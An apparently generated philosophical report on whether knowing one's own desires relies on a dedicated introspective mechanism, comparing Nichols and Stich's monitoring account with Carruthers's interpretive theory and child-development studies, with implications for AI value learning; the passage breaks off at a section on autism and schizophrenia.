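# Is Knowing What One Wants a Separate Faculty? Introspection of Desire and the Modelling of Human Values

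## What would it mean for introspection of desire to be a separate faculty?

Introspection of desire is whatever means people use to learn what they currently want without inferring it from evidence about themselves. Philosophers have discussed self-knowledge since Descartes, and psychologists have more recently added experiments. Researchers in both fields disagree about whether the mind has a distinct part that reads desires and reports them, or whether such reports come from processes that people also use for other things, such as interpreting one another, weighing options and making decisions.

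Suppose a friend asks Anna whether she wants to take a job abroad, and Anna says yes. We can distinguish her desire for the job, if she has one, her answer, and whatever process led from the desire to the answer. Anna might want the job but say no because her present employer is in the room. She might sincerely say yes without wanting the job, because she has always thought of herself as adventurous. Even when her yes is correct, her friend can't tell from the word alone how she reached it. She may have recalled that she had looked at flats in the new city three times that week, or she may have thought about the job and found it attractive.

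### Desires, values and reports

From here on, a desire is a state that disposes a person to bring something about or to welcome it. The person need not be conscious of the desire or endorse it. The definition is broad because theories of desire differ considerably. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory equates wanting something with being disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Other theories define desire by pleasure at the prospect, by the thing's appearing good, by attention that keeps returning to its merits, or by the way desire drives reward-based learning. On holistic theories, a state is a desire if it has enough of these features. The words "or to welcome" cover desires that nobody can act on, such as the hope that a committee will decide in one's favour whatever one does.

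What a desire-reading part of the mind would have to detect depends on the theory of desire. On an action-based theory, it would have to detect what Anna is disposed to do about the job, and on a pleasure-based theory, how she is disposed to feel about it. In *Pleasure and Desire*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that affective desires are quite distinct from goal states, and that many philosophers conflate the two. If so, when Anna says yes, she could be reporting that the job attracts her or that she has adopted it as a goal, and either could be true without the other.

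Values are what a person cares about in a way that an AI system meant to serve that person should respect. Philosophers disagree about how values relate to desires. Harry Frankfurt drew attention to second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, and David Lewis gave them a role in valuing. Agnieszka Jaworska instead describes caring about someone as a bundle of motives, feelings and habits of attention directed at that person's welfare. Anna may want the job but, because her father is ill, wish that she didn't want it. The definition of values does not settle which of these desires an assistant should serve.

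Roche (2023), in *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, defines introspection as a way of acquiring knowledge of one's current mental states without inference from behavioural, circumstantial or psychological evidence about oneself. This definition is deliberately weak, since it does not require introspection to be especially accurate or to work only on one's own mind. Those stronger ideas are called privileged access, a way of knowing one's own mind that is better than, or different from, what an informed observer has.

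A self-report is weaker still, since it is whatever a person says or judges about their own desires, however they reached the judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives an example of a report about an attitude made without introspection. Kate's therapist wrongly tells her that she distrusts her mother, and Kate believes it. Anna could also report a desire on someone else's word.

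### Why desire is harder to know than belief

If the friend had asked whether Anna believes the job pays well, Anna could have answered by considering whether it pays well. She can't learn what she wants just by considering the facts in this way, since, as Roche points out, people very often believe things are one way and want them to be another. In *Desires and Dispositions*, Ashwell (2009) complains that philosophers have largely neglected desire because they assume it is enough like belief for a theory of belief to cover both.

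Some desires are still easy to know. Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, grants that a thirsty person knows without effort that she wants a cool drink. Lawlor's hard cases include whether one wants to change one's line of work, move to the city, or have one's mother-in-law move in. There is no sharp line between the easy and hard cases, and people can be just as stuck over a pair of shoes. Anna's question is near the difficult end. Lawlor also notes that people who ask themselves what they want often slide into asking what they should want. Anna's friend asked what she wants, and Anna may have answered by working out what it would be sensible to want.

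Weak desires are hard to detect, and the strength of any desire is hard to judge from its effects at a given moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire describes a person whose readiness to act for a child's welfare varies with mood, sleepiness and how soon the benefit will come, although it seems unlikely that the person's care for the child changes each time. Desires can also be inactive much of the time, as when someone wants new skates for months but the desire shows itself only now and then. When the friend asked, Anna's desire may have had no effect she could notice.

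Desires can also conflict. Anna can want the job and want to stay at home without making a mistake. Ashwell argues that theorists have overlooked the possibility that one person can have conflicting behavioural dispositions. If Anna has them, answering only "yes" when asked whether she wants the job leaves out half of the truth. People nevertheless push for that answer. Lawlor observes that "I'm ambivalent" rarely lasts as a self-description, because the speaker and everyone else soon want to know which option she wants more.

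Other desires escape notice. A wish for a new inkstand might cause a person to knock over the old one without affecting her thoughts or feelings, and many philosophers accept that some desires are unconscious in roughly Freud's sense. A person can also learn of a desire and still disown it. Lawlor explains the philosopher Richard Moran's views with the example of someone who takes her therapist's word that she wants revenge but sees no reason for it, and so remains estranged from the desire. If Anna had a wish of that kind to get away from her family, she might leave it out of her answer without meaning to deceive.

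### What a component of the mind is

A "faculty" is a part of the mind with its own function. *The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) defines faculty psychology roughly as the view that explaining mental life requires many fundamentally different kinds of psychological mechanism. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the tradition runs from Aristotle to Franz Joseph Gall and declined in the nineteenth century, partly because of its association with Gall's phrenology. Critics also complained that it explained nothing, because saying that people perceive by a faculty of perception only restates that they perceive.

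The same encyclopedia distinguishes two meanings that "faculty" has always had, a capacity and the structure on which a capacity depends. Anna can usually say what she wants, so she trivially has a faculty for it in the first sense. But people can also play chess and book flights, and no faculty psychologist has thought that each of these needs a special part of the mind. The dispute is about the structural sense. Cognitive scientists try to answer the charge of emptiness by specifying a proposed component's inputs, processing and outputs.

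They often draw such components as boxes. In *Reading One's Own Mind*, Nichols and Stich draw one box for beliefs and another for desires. A practical reasoning mechanism uses both to generate sub-goals and select which goals to act on. Anna's desire for the job and her desire for lunch go in the same box because both combine with her beliefs to produce plans. A box groups states by their causal role, meaning what produces them and what they produce. Nichols and Stich say that the states in a box need not share a location in the brain and may differ systematically.

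Functional separateness is therefore different from anatomical separateness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) defines a system as functionally dissociable if damage can disable it with little or no effect on other systems. A system is strongly localised only if it runs on a fairly circumscribed set of neural circuits that do nothing else. The same circuitry can serve several functions, so a brain region that became active whenever people reported their desires might also serve other functions. The reporting process could also be distinct even if there were no such region.

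### Three tests

This report's working definition of separateness consists of three tests, and a separate component for introspecting desire would have to pass all of them. Each test has a precedent, but no single author proposes the three as a set.

The *specificity* test requires that the component respond to the desire and to little else. It is modelled on what theorists of modularity call domain specificity, a restriction on the range of inputs a system can process. Anna's yes should depend on whether she wants the job, and hardly at all on who is asking, how good the job looks from outside, or what she thinks adventurous people say. The component can use some other input, since she has to understand the question. A mechanism that also read beliefs could pass, provided its reports about desires depended on the desires.

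The *dissociation* test requires that the component can fail while desiring and planning still work, and that it can still work when desiring or planning fails. Neuropsychologists reason this way about vision, since some patients lose the ability to recognise faces but are otherwise cognitively normal. If Anna's reporting component were broken, she would still be drawn to the job, apply for the visa and look for a flat, but she could not say whether she wanted to go. In the reverse case, she might lose the ability to plan, or most of her desires, and still say accurately what she wanted. However, failing to find a dissociation is weaker evidence than finding one. Bergeron, in *Functional independence and cognitive architecture*, proposes a notion of functional independence that does not require dissociability.

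The *non-interference* test requires that using the component not change the desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* describes a similar requirement, the detection condition, which says that introspection picks up a state that already exists. Many philosophers accept this condition, but not all. Charles Taylor, as Lawlor explains, holds that how people interpret their emotions and desires partly makes those states what they are. Moran holds that a rational person asked about a desire ordinarily makes up her mind about what to desire. If Anna had no settled wish until she heard herself say yes, her answer was closer to a decision than to a report of an existing wish.

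In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (2001), the psychologist Saul Sternberg gives an experimental version of these ideas, on which two processes A and B are modules if each can be changed without changing the other. The evidence consists of two factors, F and G, and two measures, M<sub>A</sub> and M<sub>B</sub>, such that F changes M<sub>A</sub> but not M<sub>B</sub>, and G changes M<sub>B</sub> but not M<sub>A</sub>. Suppose A is Anna's desiring and B is her reporting. This raises a difficulty, because a higher salary ought to change both how much she wants the job and what she says about it, and a report that ignored the change would be useless.

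Sternberg allows for cases like this. Two processes can be separate even though one works on information that the other supplies, so long as the measure of the later process captures how it operates and not merely what it received. The right measure of Anna's reporting is then how well her answers match her desires over many questions, and not the word "yes". Separateness would predict this pattern:

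| | Raise the salary (F) | Ask in front of her employer (G) |
|---|---|---|
| How much Anna wants the job (M<sub>A</sub>) | changes | stays the same |
| How well her answers match her desires (M<sub>B</sub>) | stays the same | changes |

All four cells matter, because a measure that never changes may just be insensitive. An experimenter also needs precise data before concluding that something stayed the same. If the salary also affected the match, but the employer's presence still didn't affect the desire, Sternberg would call this partial modularity, with desiring influencing reporting but not the reverse. The lower row is harder to fill in because it requires a measure of Anna's desires other than her own answers.

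Whether the tests hold matters in practice for value learning, the project of having an AI system infer what people value from their behaviour, statements or brains. If they hold, Anna's yes is like an instrument reading. It may be inaccurate, but its errors have their own pattern, which a system could estimate and correct for without a theory of the rest of Anna's mind. Calibration would still take work. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses in its entry on self-knowledge, noted that outside measures of sensations depend on earlier introspective reports. Actions give some evidence of desires, but they also reflect beliefs, habits and fear of the boss. If the tests fail, Anna's yes is a joint product of her desire, her picture of herself, her guess about what her friend hopes to hear, and her deliberation on the spot. The system would then have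 to model how she produces the report along with the rest of her mind, and allow for the chance that its own question might have changed the desire.

Three rival accounts explain how Anna arrives at her yes. Nichols and Stich posit a monitoring mechanism, a special-purpose process that takes her desire as input and produces the belief that she has it. Carruthers holds that she interprets her own inner speech, feelings and circumstances, using the same mindreading ability with which people attribute beliefs and desires to one another. The third account is the transparency method, which Alex Byrne worked out in most detail and Roche defends for desire. On this account, Anna considers whether the job is desirable and answers accordingly.

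## Could a dedicated mechanism detect our desires?

Of the three accounts, only the monitoring mechanism would give the mind a separate component for reading desires. In 1690 John Locke wrote of an "internal Sense" with which people perceive the operations of their own minds, and in 1968 David Armstrong gave a materialist account of this inner sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection, Armstrong held that the brain scans itself and that the resulting awareness is distinct from the state it scanned. William Lycan and Alvin Goldman have since defended other inner-sense theories.

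These theories liken introspection to perception only in some respects. Roche's dissertation *Self-Knowledge* (2013) takes two essential conditions from Sydney Shoemaker, a critic of inner sense. The mental state must cause the belief about it, through a mechanism that normally produces true beliefs, and the state must exist independently of anyone's perceiving it. A tree causes Anna's belief that there is a tree in front of her, and it would be there even if she had never looked. In the same way, her desire for the job would cause her belief that she wants it, and she would have the desire even if her friend had never asked. Inner-sense theorists admit that the comparison fails in other respects. Inner sense has no organ, though Armstrong pointed out that the same is true of our awareness of our own bodily position. Someone who notices a pain in the knee also doesn't seem to have, in addition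 to the pain, a sensation of it.

Armstrong accepted that if introspection is a kind of scanning, only the way our brains are connected confines it to our own minds, and a person could conceivably be directly aware of someone else's mental states. Lycan agrees that this would be possible with some futuristic rewiring. Anna's privileged access to her desire would then depend on what that desire happens to be connected to.

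### How the mechanism would work

Nichols and Stich build on the boxes for beliefs and desires described earlier. Some desires, such as thirst, come from systems that monitor the body, while others come from practical reasoning. Practical reasoning also passes its decisions to systems that control movement. Nichols and Stich also assume that to have a desire is to have a representation that plays the causal role of a desire. Anna's desire for the job is a representation with the content *I work abroad*. If she later becomes convinced that she will go, she will have a second representation with the same content that plays the role of a belief.

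Nichols and Stich then divide mindreading into detecting and reasoning. In the 2004 version of their paper, they define detecting as attributing current mental states to someone, and reasoning as using information about those states to predict the person's other mental states, behaviour and surroundings. If I work out that you want ice cream and that you think the corner shop is the nearest place to get it, I have detected a desire and a belief, and I reason from them when I conclude that you will walk there. Both abilities draw on a body of psychological knowledge, called a theory of mind, when we apply them to other people. Nichols and Stich think that only reasoning draws on it in our own case, and that detecting our own mental states has a separate mechanism.

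Suppose the friend's question activates Anna's mechanism. It copies the representation *I work abroad* from among her desires, inserts the copy into the frame *I want that ___*, and places the result, *I want that I work abroad*, among her beliefs. Anna now believes that she wants the job and can say yes. The original representation stays among her desires and still leads her to look at flats. The mechanism doesn't use the flats she has looked at or her picture of herself as adventurous as evidence. It would detect her beliefs in the same way, using the frame *I believe that ___*, though Nichols and Stich leave open whether one mechanism does all this or several do.

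If the friend then asks Anna why she wants the job, or whether she would still want it at a lower salary, the mechanism can't provide the answer. Anna has to reason about causes and hypothetical situations, using the same theory of mind she would use to understand a colleague.

The operation is appealing partly because it is simple. A computer could easily copy an item from one store, add a prefix and put the result in another. Nichols (2000), in *The Mind's "I" and the Theory of Mind's "I"*, calls the mechanism an introspection module. Like the perceptual systems that were Fodor's main examples of modules, it has one task, appears early in childhood and works fast. Nichols is more cautious about encapsulation, the restriction that keeps a module from using information held elsewhere in the mind. The mechanism may not be strictly encapsulated, but it resembles an encapsulated module because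 it does no general-purpose reasoning.

Nichols suggests that people have such a mechanism because it lets them use their own states as a guide to other people's. Young children who see someone in distress tend to offer their own teddy bear or blanket, and adults, too, sometimes assume that others want what they want. This habit produces errors, but Nichols thinks it also accounts for much successful mindreading. Goldman (2000), in *The Mentalizing Folk*, quotes a similar proposal by the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey that introspection evolved because it let social animals model one another. Both proposals are conjectures about what the mechanism could have been good for, and Nichols concedes that there is no direct evidence from other species.

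### The arguments for it

Nichols and Stich argue mainly against the "theory theory" of self-awareness, which says that people learn about their own minds by applying their theory of mind to themselves. They find its defenders vague about what evidence people use to do this, so they consider three possibilities.

On the first, the evidence is one's own behaviour and circumstances, and what one remembers about oneself. Nichols and Stich recall the joke in which one behaviourist greets another with "You're fine. How am I?" Someone sitting still can say what they want to do, what they intend and what they are imagining, often in great detail. Anna on a park bench can report that she wants the job, would like some lunch and hopes it won't rain. An observer would have almost no evidence of any of this. Anna also has her memories, but Nichols and Stich think it absurd to suppose that memory and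 behaviour together could support so many accurate answers.

They support this with experiments in which people report their thoughts while solving problems, or just afterwards. In one study that the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon discuss, subjects think aloud while multiplying 36 by 24. Researchers can work out the required steps in advance, then compare them with the subject's report and check the subject's answer. A match is good reason to think that the report is accurate. In another study, by Hamilton and Sanford, subjects saw two letters, such as R and P, and judged whether they were in alphabetical order. Asked afterwards how they had done it, they said that they had run through a stretch of the alphabet, such as L to T. The time they had taken correlated with the number of letters they reported. This is impressive because the subjects could hardly have inferred the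 length of the string from their outward behaviour.

The results don't show that all reports about the mind are equally good. According to Von Eckhardt (2017), in *Introspection, psychology of*, Ericsson and Simon used a model of how people generate such reports to identify when the reports are reliable. Both experiments also concern passing thoughts during a task with a known solution. A researcher has no analysis of the steps involved in wanting a job abroad to compare with Anna's answer. Extending the results from arithmetic to desire therefore assumes that the same kind of process produces both reports.

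The second possibility is that people have private evidence in addition to their behaviour. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, a theory theorist, suggested that we might vaguely detect internal activity, which she called "the Cartesian buzz". Nichols and Stich reply that they have no serious idea what the buzz is, or how detecting it could lead someone to conclude that they want to spend next Christmas in Paris.

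The remaining possibility is that the theory of mind has access to the desires themselves. Nichols and Stich argue that the theory would then contribute nothing substantial. If the information that Anna wants to work abroad is already available, she can form the belief that she wants to by copying the representation and adding a prefix, without using a theory of human psychology.

This last argument is hard to answer only for someone who grants that the theory of mind has access to desires, which Carruthers does not. On his interpretive account, people can introspect inner speech and imagery, but not the desires themselves. On the park bench, Anna might hear herself think "I'd love that", picture the new city and feel her mood lift. No observer has this evidence, and it is much more specific than a buzz. Her ability to report her desires while sitting still shows that she relies on something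 private, but this need not be the desire itself. The think-aloud results have the same limitation, because Carruthers allows that people can introspect a string of letters they silently recite. Nichols and Stich also appeal to differences between how children come to know their own minds and how they come to know other minds, and to clinical cases in which one ability seems to survive damage to the other.

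### Telling a desire from a belief

So far we have assumed that the mechanism can identify the representation it copies as a desire. Roche separates two tasks that any such mechanism must perform. The content task is to get *I work abroad* right, which copying does well. The typing task is to choose between *I want that ___*, *I believe that ___* and *I intend that ___*. Copying doesn't help with this task, because the mechanism always produces a belief, whatever kind of state it started from. *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection* illustrates the problem with a baseball fan who might hope, despair or predict that the Yankees will win. These states have the same content but license different conclusions.

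The mechanism can't simply notice which box the representation came from, because a box stands for a causal role, not a place in the brain. A causal role is a relation to other things, and a mechanism that examines one representation can't observe such a relation directly. Roche compares this with meeting a married man called John. You can see John's ring, but you have to infer that he is married, and you can do that only because rings and marriages usually go together.

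Something similar must therefore hold in the brain. According to Roche, for each causal role that defines a type of attitude, there must be a directly detectable property, or a set of such properties, that nearly all states with that role have and nearly all others lack. The correlation need not be perfect, since the mechanism only has to be reliable. Nichols and Stich don't say what the property might be. Goldman once suggested that they could avoid the difficulty by positing a separate mechanism for each type of attitude, though he thought this unparsimonious. Roche replies that this wouldn't avoid the difficulty, because a mechanism that reads only desires still has to be built so that only desires get into it.

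Goldman's own answer in the early 1990s was that people recognise their mental states by how they feel. This is plausible for headaches and itches, and Goldman thought it might extend to attitudes, since doubt, surprise and disappointment also seem to feel like something. In 2000 he still wrote of a "desire experience" that a child knows from her own case and attributes to other creatures when she sees them move by themselves.

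Nichols and Stich distinguish two versions of the view that we detect our mental states by how they feel. On the stronger version, feelings reveal both the type of a state and its content. They point out that believing that 17 is prime feels no different from believing that 19 is prime, and that neither seems to feel like much at all. They add that nobody has any idea how to build a device that responds to the feel of a state, whereas a copying device is easy to build. On the weaker version, feelings reveal only the type. They object that this doesn't explain how anyone knows the content.

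The criticism of the stronger version is convincing. The obvious way to repair the weaker version is to use feelings to determine the type of attitude and copying to determine its content. Nichols and Stich can hardly object that this is incomplete, because feelings would supply the part their own account lacks. By 2006 Goldman had adopted copying for content, but he had also given up on feelings for type. He doubted that every kind of attitude has its own feel, and noted that unconscious states presumably have none, although people may be able to detect some of them. He proposed instead that introspection classifies states by their neural properties. His evidence was that different bodily sensations have dedicated neural circuits, but he admitted that attitudes such as beliefs and desires probably don't.

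Roche also considers neural properties the best candidate, for a reason that helps Nichols and Stich. Whatever makes a representation act as a desire must have some physical basis. Anna's practical reasoning has to treat *I work abroad* differently depending on whether she wants it or believes it, so her brain must already respond to some difference between the two. A monitoring mechanism could respond to the same difference. However, desires might have many different physical bases, just as corkscrews may work by one lever or two. The mechanism could respond to any of a handful of bases, but not to an open-ended variety. In 2013 Roche knew of no data on how the brain realises such attitudes, and so regarded the question as open.

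Work specifically on desire has returned to the appeal to feeling. Peterson (2017), in *A Puzzle about Desire*, sets out three claims that cannot all be true: all desires are dispositions, people have privileged access to some of their desires, and nobody has privileged access to a disposition. The reason for the third is that knowing a disposition means knowing what one would do in various circumstances, and the natural evidence for that is past behaviour, which other people can observe too. Peterson rejects the first claim and argues that people know their desires through a distinctive feeling of attraction. Nichols and Stich could reject the third instead. A chemist can tell from a crystal's structure that it is soluble, without dropping it in water, and the mechanism might likewise detect the basis of a disposition without testing what the person would do.

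Feelings of attraction are a more plausible way to detect desire than the feelings Goldman proposed were for belief. Peterson's example is a man stranded in the Nevada desert without water, who would clearly feel his thirst. But Anna may have adopted the job as a goal without feeling drawn to it, or she may want it while her mind is on something else. A mechanism that relied on feelings would at best detect the affective desires that Carruthers distinguishes from goals, so it would miss some of what she wants.

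### Reading how strong a desire is

Suppose the mechanism sorts states correctly, and Anna mildly wants the job but desperately wants to stay near her father. Copying gives her two beliefs of the same form, *I want that I work abroad* and *I want that I stay near my father*. Neither belief indicates which desire is stronger. This is another of Goldman's objections to Nichols and Stich, and it matters a good deal in practice because people who ask what someone wants usually need to know what that person would give up for it.

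Nichols and Stich could suppose that each desire carries a marker of its strength, which the mechanism copies along with the content. But the mechanism would have to be able to detect the marker in the representation itself, so the typing problem would return in a new form. Jorge Morales deals with strength directly. He models introspection on the way perceivers detect faint signals, so that a stronger conscious experience normally produces a stronger introspective response. This suits cravings and pains better than Anna's case, because what she feels when her friend asks will vary with her mood and how tired she is, even if what she would give up for the job stays the same. Christopher Hill, who also defends a detection account, thinks that judgements about lasting desires require complicated searches through long-term memory. If he is right, the simple copying device is at most one part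 of the process. More radically, the mind may not store desires as separate items that a mechanism could copy.

### Where errors come from

Nobody in this tradition claims that inner sense is infallible. Introspection can mislead people, as perception sometimes does. A monitoring mechanism could misclassify an intention as a desire, or suffer damage. It also works only when activated, so Anna could have a desire for months without believing that she had it.

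Nichols and Stich attribute many well-known errors to reasoning instead. In a 1966 experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, people tolerated stronger electric shocks if they had taken a placebo that they expected to cause palpitations, irregular breathing and butterflies in the stomach. Most denied that what they had heard about the pill made any difference. Nichols and Stich consider this a mistake about what caused one's behaviour, and so a failure of theory of mind. Anna could likewise know that she wants the job but be wrong to think the salary is the reason.

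Nichols and Stich also allow that theory of mind can produce beliefs about one's current states. Anna might conclude that she wants the job because she has always taken jobs abroad, while her monitoring mechanism produces the belief that she wants to stay. They treat which belief would guide what she says as an empirical question. That is reasonable, but it makes the account difficult to test. A defender can attribute correct reports to the mechanism and incorrect ones to theory of mind, so a list of errors alone cannot refute the account. A fair test needs an independent way to tell which process produced a given report.

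### What the mechanism would satisfy

If Nichols and Stich are right about the mechanism, and if something in the brain marks desires as desires, the mechanism passes the specificity test. Its output depends on the desire it copies, not on the friend's hopes or the job's reputation. Anna's spoken answer is less specific, because it may come from her theory of mind or be a lie.

The mechanism would also pass the dissociation test. Practical reasoning doesn't need it, so Anna could lose the mechanism and still pursue the job, though she could discover that she wanted the job only by drawing the conclusion her friend would draw. The mechanism, in turn, could copy a desire without practical reasoning. Nichols and Stich attach great importance to this separability. They say that if someone called the mechanism part of theory of mind but agreed that damage could remove it selectively, no substantive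 disagreement would remain. Their clinical evidence, though, concerns whether self-reading is separable from reading other people, not whether reporting desires is separable from having them and acting on them.

A copying device easily passes the non-interference test, since copying leaves the original unchanged. The new belief can have later effects, for instance if Anna tells her family that she wants to go and then becomes keener, but those are effects of what she does with the knowledge. Inner-sense theories that rely on attention have more difficulty passing the test. Hill holds that attending to an experience can amplify it, enrich it or even create it. If Anna finds out what she wants by attending to a feeling of attraction, her friend's question may make the job more attractive to her.

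## Do we read our own minds the way we read other people's?

If Anna has a monitoring mechanism, she learns what she wants in a way that her friend can't. On the rival view, Anna and her friend use the same ability to work out what she wants, but Anna has more evidence. Nichols and Stich trace this idea, the theory theory of self-awareness, to the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who proposed in 1956 that people apply one theory of the mind both to others and to themselves. Gopnik and the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff later defended it. They hold that people seem to perceive their own mental states directly but don't, and that self-knowledge depends as much on experience of other people as on experience of oneself.

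According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many simulationists think the opposite, that people understand others by first considering what they themselves would do. Anna's friend would imagine being offered the job, find it appealing, and conclude that Anna probably wants it. The friend must already be able to tell what they find appealing, so simulation can't explain how people know their own desires.

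Theory theorists agree that Anna infers her yes, using the same psychological knowledge that she would apply to a colleague. They say much less about what she infers it from. In one version, she has only the kind of evidence an observer would have. Nichols and Stich call this "the crazy version" and are reluctant to claim that anyone really holds it. They also argue that if her theory of mind had access to the desires themselves, she would not need the theory to know them. In the remaining version, which they call under-described, Anna also has private evidence, and the theory theory depends on whether someone can say what that evidence is.

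### What the mindreading system receives

Carruthers, in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, proposes what he calls the interpretive sensory-access theory. He argues that a single faculty, mindreading, produces all our knowledge of attitudes such as belief, desire and decision, whether they are our own or other people's. This faculty has access only to sensory material that the person is attending to and that the brain has "broadcast" to many of its systems. For Anna, this includes what she sees herself do, her mental images of the new city, the sentences she says silently to herself, and the lift in her mood. The faculty can combine these with what she knows about her situation and her past.

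Anna's desires, goals and decisions are not among the inputs to her mindreading faculty. When she silently says "I'd love that", the faculty receives a sentence, much as it would if her friend had said it aloud, and has to infer which attitude the sentence expresses. Anna may want the job, or she may be enjoying a fantasy she has no wish to carry out. Carruthers accepts that two conclusions follow from this view: there are hardly any kinds of conscious propositional attitude (a state such as believing or wanting that something is so), and there is no conscious agency.

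A commentator on Carruthers's essay raises a problem about evidence. If Anna infers a desire from the sentence "I'd love that", she seems to need some reason to think that her inner speech usually matches her desires, and it is hard to see how she could have confirmed this without some other way of knowing them. The commentator makes this point about belief rather than desire, and allows that interpretation may not be such an inference. The problem is less serious if the faculty only has to be reliable, since people do many things reliably without being able to justify their method. Anna can also compare her inner speech with what she later does.

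### Why it seems direct

People don't usually feel that they are interpreting themselves. Carruthers explains this with two rules that he thinks the mindreading faculty contains: if someone thinks they are in a mental state, they are in it, and if they think they are not, they are not. The rules save effort when we interpret people who describe their own minds, because we can take their word for it. When Anna applies the rules to herself, they imply that she can't be wrong. If she asks whether she could be wrong about wanting the job, the question will baffle her until she thinks about self-deception or reads some psychology.

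The rules also discourage Anna from checking her interpretation of her own words. If her friend says "I'd love that" in a flat voice, or if a misunderstanding would cause problems, Anna will stop to consider whether the friend is only being polite. But Carruthers thinks she almost always accepts her first interpretation of her own sentence. That may be true of her thirst, but it is less plausible for the job. In Lawlor's hard cases, people do question the first answer that comes to mind and wonder whether they really want to move to the city.

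Carruthers also points out that philosophers have often been sceptical about eyesight, which is generally reliable, but never, he says, about knowledge of their own thoughts. General reliability therefore can't explain why people feel so sure of what they think. The two rules can explain it, but they are a conjecture, and someone with a monitoring mechanism would presumably feel just as sure, so the feeling of directness doesn't favour either account. In *Which actions?*, Carruthers calls philosophers' reliance on introspection and intuition "bankrupt", so he at least would not want to rest much on that feeling.

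### Where pleasure fits

Felt pleasure complicates the theory, because Carruthers now defines a desire as a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it (*Explaining our Actions*, 2025). He distinguishes desires of this kind from goals. When Anna imagines living abroad, brain networks that assess value respond with some degree of pleasure, which becomes part of the imagined scene. The pleasure carries information about adaptive value, but Anna experiences it only as a more or less pleasant quality. According to Carruthers's *On Valence* (2023), people choosing between options they have imagined in this way generally pick the one with the highest overall valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant it feels, unless an existing goal gets in the way.

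The mindreading faculty can receive imagery and feeling. So if Anna's desire is a conscious, pleasant image of life abroad, the faculty seems to receive the desire itself, or most of it, and not just evidence for it. This suggests that people know some of their desires more directly than they know their beliefs or goals, and it brings Carruthers close to Peterson's view that people know their desires through a feeling of attraction. It is consistent with the claim that there are hardly any conscious propositional attitudes, because Carruthers now denies that desires are propositional attitudes.

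Anna would still have to interpret the pleasant image by recognising it as a desire and working out what pleases her about it, which could be the city, the salary or the thought of herself as adventurous. Pleasure can also be unconscious. Carruthers's example is the signals the gut sends to deep parts of the brain when food contains sugar and fat. A goal that Anna adopted last year may give her no pleasure now.

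If desires work like this, the friend's question may help to create what Anna reports, because it leads her to imagine the job, and imagining it produces the pleasure. Her expectations also matter. Carruthers cites research in which people found a wine tastier because they expected it to taste good. Likewise, if Anna believes that adventurous people enjoy moving abroad and thinks of herself as adventurous, imagining the move may become more pleasant. Her yes would be accurate, but it would fail the non-interference test. Nichols and Stich would also have to revise their mechanism, because copying *I work abroad* would leave out the pleasure that, on this view, makes the state a desire and determines its strength.

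### What young children get wrong

Researchers have tried to decide between the accounts by studying children, whose understanding of minds is still incomplete. If children use one theory for every mind, a gap in that theory should lead them to make the same mistakes about themselves as about others. Nichols and Stich suppose instead that the monitoring mechanism is innate and works early, so young children should be able to report their own current states even when they misjudge other people's.

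In 1991, Gopnik and Virginia Slaughter published the main study that includes desire. They put children in one mental state, changed it, and asked them to report the original state. According to the abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, four-year-olds could generally report all their past states, and three-year-olds reported past pretences, images and perceptions extremely well. The three-year-olds had more trouble with past desires. In one task, the experimenters went to a daycare centre just before snack time and asked children whether they were hungry. They let those who said yes eat as much as they wanted, then asked whether they had been hungry before the snack. Nichols and Stich report that 30–40% of the three-year-olds wrongly said they had been in their current state all along.

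This result concerns a desire the children no longer had. Before the snack, the same children had said they were hungry. A mechanism that reads current desires could have worked perfectly then, and the children could have made their mistake later, by judging their earlier desire from how they felt after the snack.

Gopnik and Meltzoff nevertheless took the result as support for the theory theory, because three-year-olds fail a task about another person at a similar rate. In that task, which John Flavell and colleagues designed, children see Ellie taste a cookie and look disgusted, and then say whether Ellie thinks it is yummy. Nichols and Stich object that the task is about what Ellie thinks of the cookie, not what she wants, and that it relies on an expression of disgust. For a fair comparison, a child who has just eaten could watch another child start a snack and then answer "Is he hungry?"

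More recently, researchers have asked matching questions about the future. Martin-Ordas and Atance's *What will you want tomorrow?* describes an experiment in which children aged three to seven ate pretzels until they were thirsty. The children then predicted whether they would want pretzels or water the next day, and did the same for a thirsty experimenter who preferred pretzels. They were right more often about the experimenter than about themselves, but they did not choose pretzels significantly more often than chance in either case. Their own thirst seems to have misled them, though other factors may have contributed.

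Martin-Ordas and Atance therefore tested 144 children aged three to five in a version where the child was not thirsty. In the key condition, the experimenter said she had just eaten a bag of salted crisps, was very thirsty, and liked crisps more than water. Only 36–38% of the children in each age group predicted that she would want crisps the next day, compared with 92% of the 12 adults in the same condition. The researchers conclude that young children have trouble understanding how thirst comes and goes.

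The same gap in knowledge could explain some of children's mistakes about their own future desires, as a theory theorist would expect. But predicting a desire is different from detecting one, and Nichols and Stich agree that people use theory of mind to make predictions, including about themselves. So these experiments don't show whether children use theory of mind to find out what they want now.

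Tasks about other mental states allow closer comparisons, and in several of them three-year-olds do better with their own states. Nichols and Stich describe a task in which children could say whether they knew what was in a box. They did significantly worse when asked whether another child knew, even though they had seen whether that child looked inside. Gopnik and Slaughter showed children a drawing of a turtle that seemed to be standing when viewed from one seat and lying on its back when viewed from another. After changing seats, 75% of three-year-olds could say how the turtle had first looked to them. In a separate study, only 33–50% could say how such a picture looked to someone else.

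These differences count heavily against the crazy version of the theory theory. They are less of a problem for Carruthers, who holds that children have private access to what they see and imagine, so a child can find out whether she knows what is in a box by trying to picture the contents. A similar difference for desires would be more informative, but these tasks don't measure one.

### Autism and schizophrenia

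Nichols and Stich also argue from a double dissociation, in which each of two abilities can be impaired without the other. They propose that autistic people have difficulty reading other people's minds but have an intact mechanism for monitoring their own, and that the reverse is true of some people with schizophrenia.

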